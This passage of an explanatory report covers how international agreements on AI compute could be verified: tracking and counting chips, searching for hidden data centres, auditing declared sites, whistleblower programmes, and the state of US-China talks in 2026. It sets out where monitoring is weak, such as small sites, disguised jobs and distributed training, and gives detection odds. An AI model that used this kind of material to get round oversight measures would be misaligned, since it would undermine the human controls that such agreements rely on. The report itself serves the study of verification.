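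Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work in much the same way, into keeping new chips under control, finding hidden chips, and preventing the misuse of monitored ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the restricted level of AI falls. The other two tasks concern chips already counted, which inspectors can watch just as closely whether a violation requires 100,000 chips or 100. Even so, two of the eight proposals they compared include no measure for finding hidden sites.

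### Following new chips from the factory

Chip tracking is feasible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, the parties would normally not let chips go anywhere else, and a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

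If tracking failed, the parties could halt all production of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few factories make them, but they leave out the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which would be enormous.

Chip tracking has to become more accurate as production grows. If factories made 20 million H100-equivalents in a year and 2% escaped tracking, hidden players could gain 400,000, enough for four projects of 100,000 each. If production rose tenfold, the parties would have to cut the share that escapes to 0.2% to keep the total at 400,000.

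Chips could also help show where they are. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that answer signals from servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than five milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. The method reveals only a rough location and nothing about what the chip is doing, so it gives away little secret information. However, each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Chips would need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on them.

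The main gap is the chips that companies sold before tracking began. If no new chips go untracked, the parties need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts, and the hidden stock then shrinks as chips wear out. Hidden factories are not yet a serious worry, because a factory for frontier chips is too big and complex to build in secret. That could change if much simpler chips became good enough for AI development, but even then a factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

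### Accounting for chips already sold

Each government would declare the existing chips that its companies and agencies own. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Investigators would then compare the declarations with sales records. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracing chips this way instead of hoping to spot secret data centres. Inspectors could start now if governments let them in.

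Even honest records never balance exactly. If sales records show a million chips going to one country, which declares 960,000 and has receipts for another 25,000 that it scrapped, the remaining 15,000 might be in a secret data centre, or their paperwork might have been lost. If ordinary errors come to 1% of the total, or 10,000 chips, a gap of 8,000 would not stand out, yet by the earlier arithmetic 8,000 H100s are enough to train a model with 10^26 operations in a year. Reconciled records are therefore good at ruling out very large hidden projects but not small ones.

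Scher and Thiergart think export controls help the search for undeclared AI development because the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also give buyers in China a reason to hide chips they would otherwise own openly. An agreement could remove part of that reason by letting owners declare smuggled chips without penalty.

A register of owners would still miss a secret project that rents its chips. Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such checks, while seven include a register of chip locations.

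A register of how much computing power a country has, and which buildings contain it, would give rivals more information than most governments now disclose. A government that fears sabotage of its data centres might see the register as a list of targets. The parties could limit the risk by publishing only totals and giving the full register only to inspectors, though they would then have to trust the inspectors to keep it secret.

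### Searching for hidden data centres

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Smaller sites produce less heat, so the equipment they need to remove it is less distinctive. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
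|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Outdoor units like ordinary air conditioning | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

Koopmanschap and Barten call satellites reliable for finding data centres above 10 megawatts. Joshua Clymer's program, which looks for data centres in satellite images, found every test site above that size and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to show how often the program misses small ones, since a program that finds half of them would still miss all four 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

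The figure also describes sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say searchers could not confidently rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

The smallest site that satellites can reliably find will hold more computing power as chips improve. At the rate that Scher and Thiergart estimate, a 10-megawatt site filled with chips two years newer would hold about 2.6 times as much. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a project needs, so a dangerous project becomes more likely to fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

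Searches can also produce many false leads. If five hidden data centres stood among 100,000 candidate buildings, and a search flagged all five along with 1% of the others, investigators would have about 1,000 false leads. They would need another source of information to choose among the flagged buildings.

Electricity records could help investigators find undeclared data centres, which use nearly the same amount of power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough that investigators could plausibly check every one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a data centre of that size. Large data centres can also be confused with cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States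 has 137 known sites averaging about 75 megawatts each.

Electricity records and aerial photographs work better against hidden players than against hidden defectors, because both depend on the government's cooperation. A utility can report a company that is hiding from its own government, but a government that is itself cheating can withhold or falsify the records. Satellites can photograph a country without its government's permission. Aircraft can take closer pictures, but a government can refuse to let them fly over.

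### People who know

Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's consent, using spies, intercepted communications and records of chip shipments. The American think tank IFP argued in a 2026 report that monitoring devices are useful only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, so the other verification measures depend on intelligence work. If governments wanted an agreement before the devices were ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking at declared sites too. But other governments can't easily verify an agency's findings.

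*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. These would give staff a private way to report a narrow set of violations, with rewards and protection from their own government. Inspectors could also interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well either would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

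In the earlier example, a project with 200 employees had an 18% chance of exposure each year if each person had a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing it. A programme that raised each person's chance to five in 1,000 would raise the project's annual chance of exposure to 63%. If only 20 people knew about the project, that chance would be just under 10%, even at the higher individual rate.

Secret projects may soon have fewer potential whistleblowers, because AI systems could replace most of their researchers. IFP notes that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. Scher and Thiergart's report includes an idea that might partly make up for the loss of whistleblowers: training AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems with a few years of work but could be extremely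 difficult for more capable ones. It also wouldn't affect a system that a secret project had trained for itself.

A whistleblower programme exposes secrets only when somebody reports a violation. But a government may fear that staff will use it to pass on other secrets, or that a rival's agents will pose as whistleblowers. Narrow rules about what staff may report would reduce that risk. Better lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology.

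Researchers have also studied how violators might evade detection, including by spreading training over many sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes countermeasures. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, and its draft agreement would require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The new proposal adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which MIRI estimates would nearly double the cost of evasion and force a violator to use five times as many sites.

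More sites mean more chances of discovery. If each site had a one-in-10,000 chance of exposure in a year, the chance that somebody found at least one would be 63% for a network of 10,000 sites and 99% for a network of 50,000. Finding one site does not expose the rest, so MIRI would also let the main parties demand short-notice inspections and look for evidence of connections to other sites. MIRI concludes that a violator is highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. That seems plausible for a network of this size, but MIRI's figures come from a simulation that extrapolates beyond any scale that developers have tried. If better algorithms let a violator use only 100 sites, the chance of exposure in the same example would be 1%.

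### Monitoring declared data centres

A hidden defector does not need a secret building if it can misuse one it has declared. To detect such misuse, Baker and colleagues say, inspectors have to check both that the computing work a party reports happened as reported and that the report accounts for all chip time.

The second check is an audit of chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 4.4 million remain, enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below a limit of 10^25. But 20 such data centres with the same gap would together have enough unexplained time for more than 10^26 operations, so an agreement has to limit the total unexplained time across all sites.

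To check that the reported work is genuine, inspectors can re-run a random sample of it and compare the results. If they re-run one job in every 1,000, a violator who disguised 5,000 pieces of forbidden work as ordinary jobs would face a 99% chance that at least one is checked. With only 100 disguised jobs, the chance would be below 10%, so the rules must also limit the size of each job. Re-running must reproduce the original result closely enough that small numerical differences don't look like cheating.

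The results of these checks are only as reliable as the records of what the chips did. These records could come from security features inside the chips, from network taps that copy the data passing between chips, or from sensors that measure things such as power use. Features inside the chips give the most complete information, but a government may not trust a chip that its rival's suppliers made. Technicians could add some types of taps and sensors to existing data centres. Power use alone is weak evidence, because a determined violator could make forbidden work look like permitted work.

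A simpler approach is to restrict what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data at full speed, but the link to other groups would be just fast enough to carry text to and from users. At ten megabytes a second, that link would take about 28 hours to send one full update of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. A large training run needs many such exchanges, so the limit would slow it drastically. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build the limits with minor changes to existing technology. Research on training with less communication could make the limits less effective over time.

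Monitoring at declared sites puts the most secrets at risk. The data passing through a tap may include users' messages, valuable research methods and the model itself. A device that can switch off a rival's chips is also a potential weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Their other safeguards include monitoring only large collections of chips and using technology that reveals only whether a party broke a rule. As a last resort, inspectors can have the power cut and confirm that it stays off, which reveals very little but also stops the permitted work.

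### Three packages and how ready they are

Scher and Thiergart propose starting with inspections and gradually replacing them with technology. They mainly argue that inspectors' access can often substitute for devices that do not yet exist. A government that refuses to let inspectors into its data centres may have to wait for chips and sensors that can collect the same information remotely. They estimate that engineers could design and test one device for monitoring a chip's activity in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Most of the other technology needs years of research.

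Baker and colleagues describe six redundant layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance alone. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 98%.

But the last three layers all depend on what people know and whether they reveal it, so a small and loyal team could defeat all three. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the figure would fall to 94%, and to 50% at a hidden site without taps, sensors or trusted chips. The layers therefore provide the most redundancy at declared sites, where the parties need it least.

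*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a narrower system that technicians could quickly add to existing data centres. Network taps would record the work, and computers would re-run it to check that it matched the declaration. Re-running usually requires a computer that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Cankaya proposes that each side supply computers it trusts and that the two sides compare the results under strict confidentiality. The system covers only declared data centres, so finding hidden ones would require a separate search.

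| Part | State of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | Usable now | Governments must allow access |
| Satellite images and intelligence work | In use for other purposes | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now | Nobody knows how well they would work against a government |
| Software that finds data centres in images | Research prototype | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
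| Security features in chips | Early versions on sale | Not secure enough against a government |
| Network taps with re-running | Mostly designs | Protecting secrets and resisting tampering |
| A computing centre that both sides trust | Design only | Each side must rule out tampering by the other |

According to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, and most of the promising technologies have no working prototype. Testing them is expensive for small research groups, since one rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. Such a cluster would still cost only about 1% as much as the servers for a secret project with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

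IFP recommends a pilot data centre that outsiders can fully verify and a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use small clusters. The organisers would pay teams for cheating without getting caught and for proving that others had cheated. The contest could measure how likely monitoring is to catch people who are trying to evade it, which the field badly needs to know. But each team would know where the others' clusters were, so the contest would test the monitoring of declared sites, not the search for hidden ones.

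IFP argues that without better technology, governments that wanted a reliable agreement soon would need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. They could stop AI development more easily than they could slow or redirect it, because checking that a data centre is off is simpler than checking what it is doing.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, but not to verify anything. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* that President Trump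 had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage provides for declarations, inspections or any other check. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

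Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments should report, or what they should do after an alert. The governments also plan to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That could help them agree on what counts as a dangerous model, which any limit would require.

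Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

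Military AI is also a poor place to start verification. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. The software in a drone is also much harder to inspect than a large data centre.

An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, so it cannot reveal a project that a government is hiding or has not noticed. It might still reduce the harm from false alarms, because a government that found chips missing could ask its partner about them before making an accusation. But the channel's announced purpose is to report incidents involving AI models, and neither government has said it would answer questions about chips.

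Chip controls remain a source of conflict, and chip tracking would require the US and China to cooperate on the same technology that the US is trying to deny China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers can rent. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

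IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures jointly with China, without committing either side to an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Joint tests of network taps on a small, purpose-built cluster would fit that description, since neither side would have to open a working data centre. The two countries' leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
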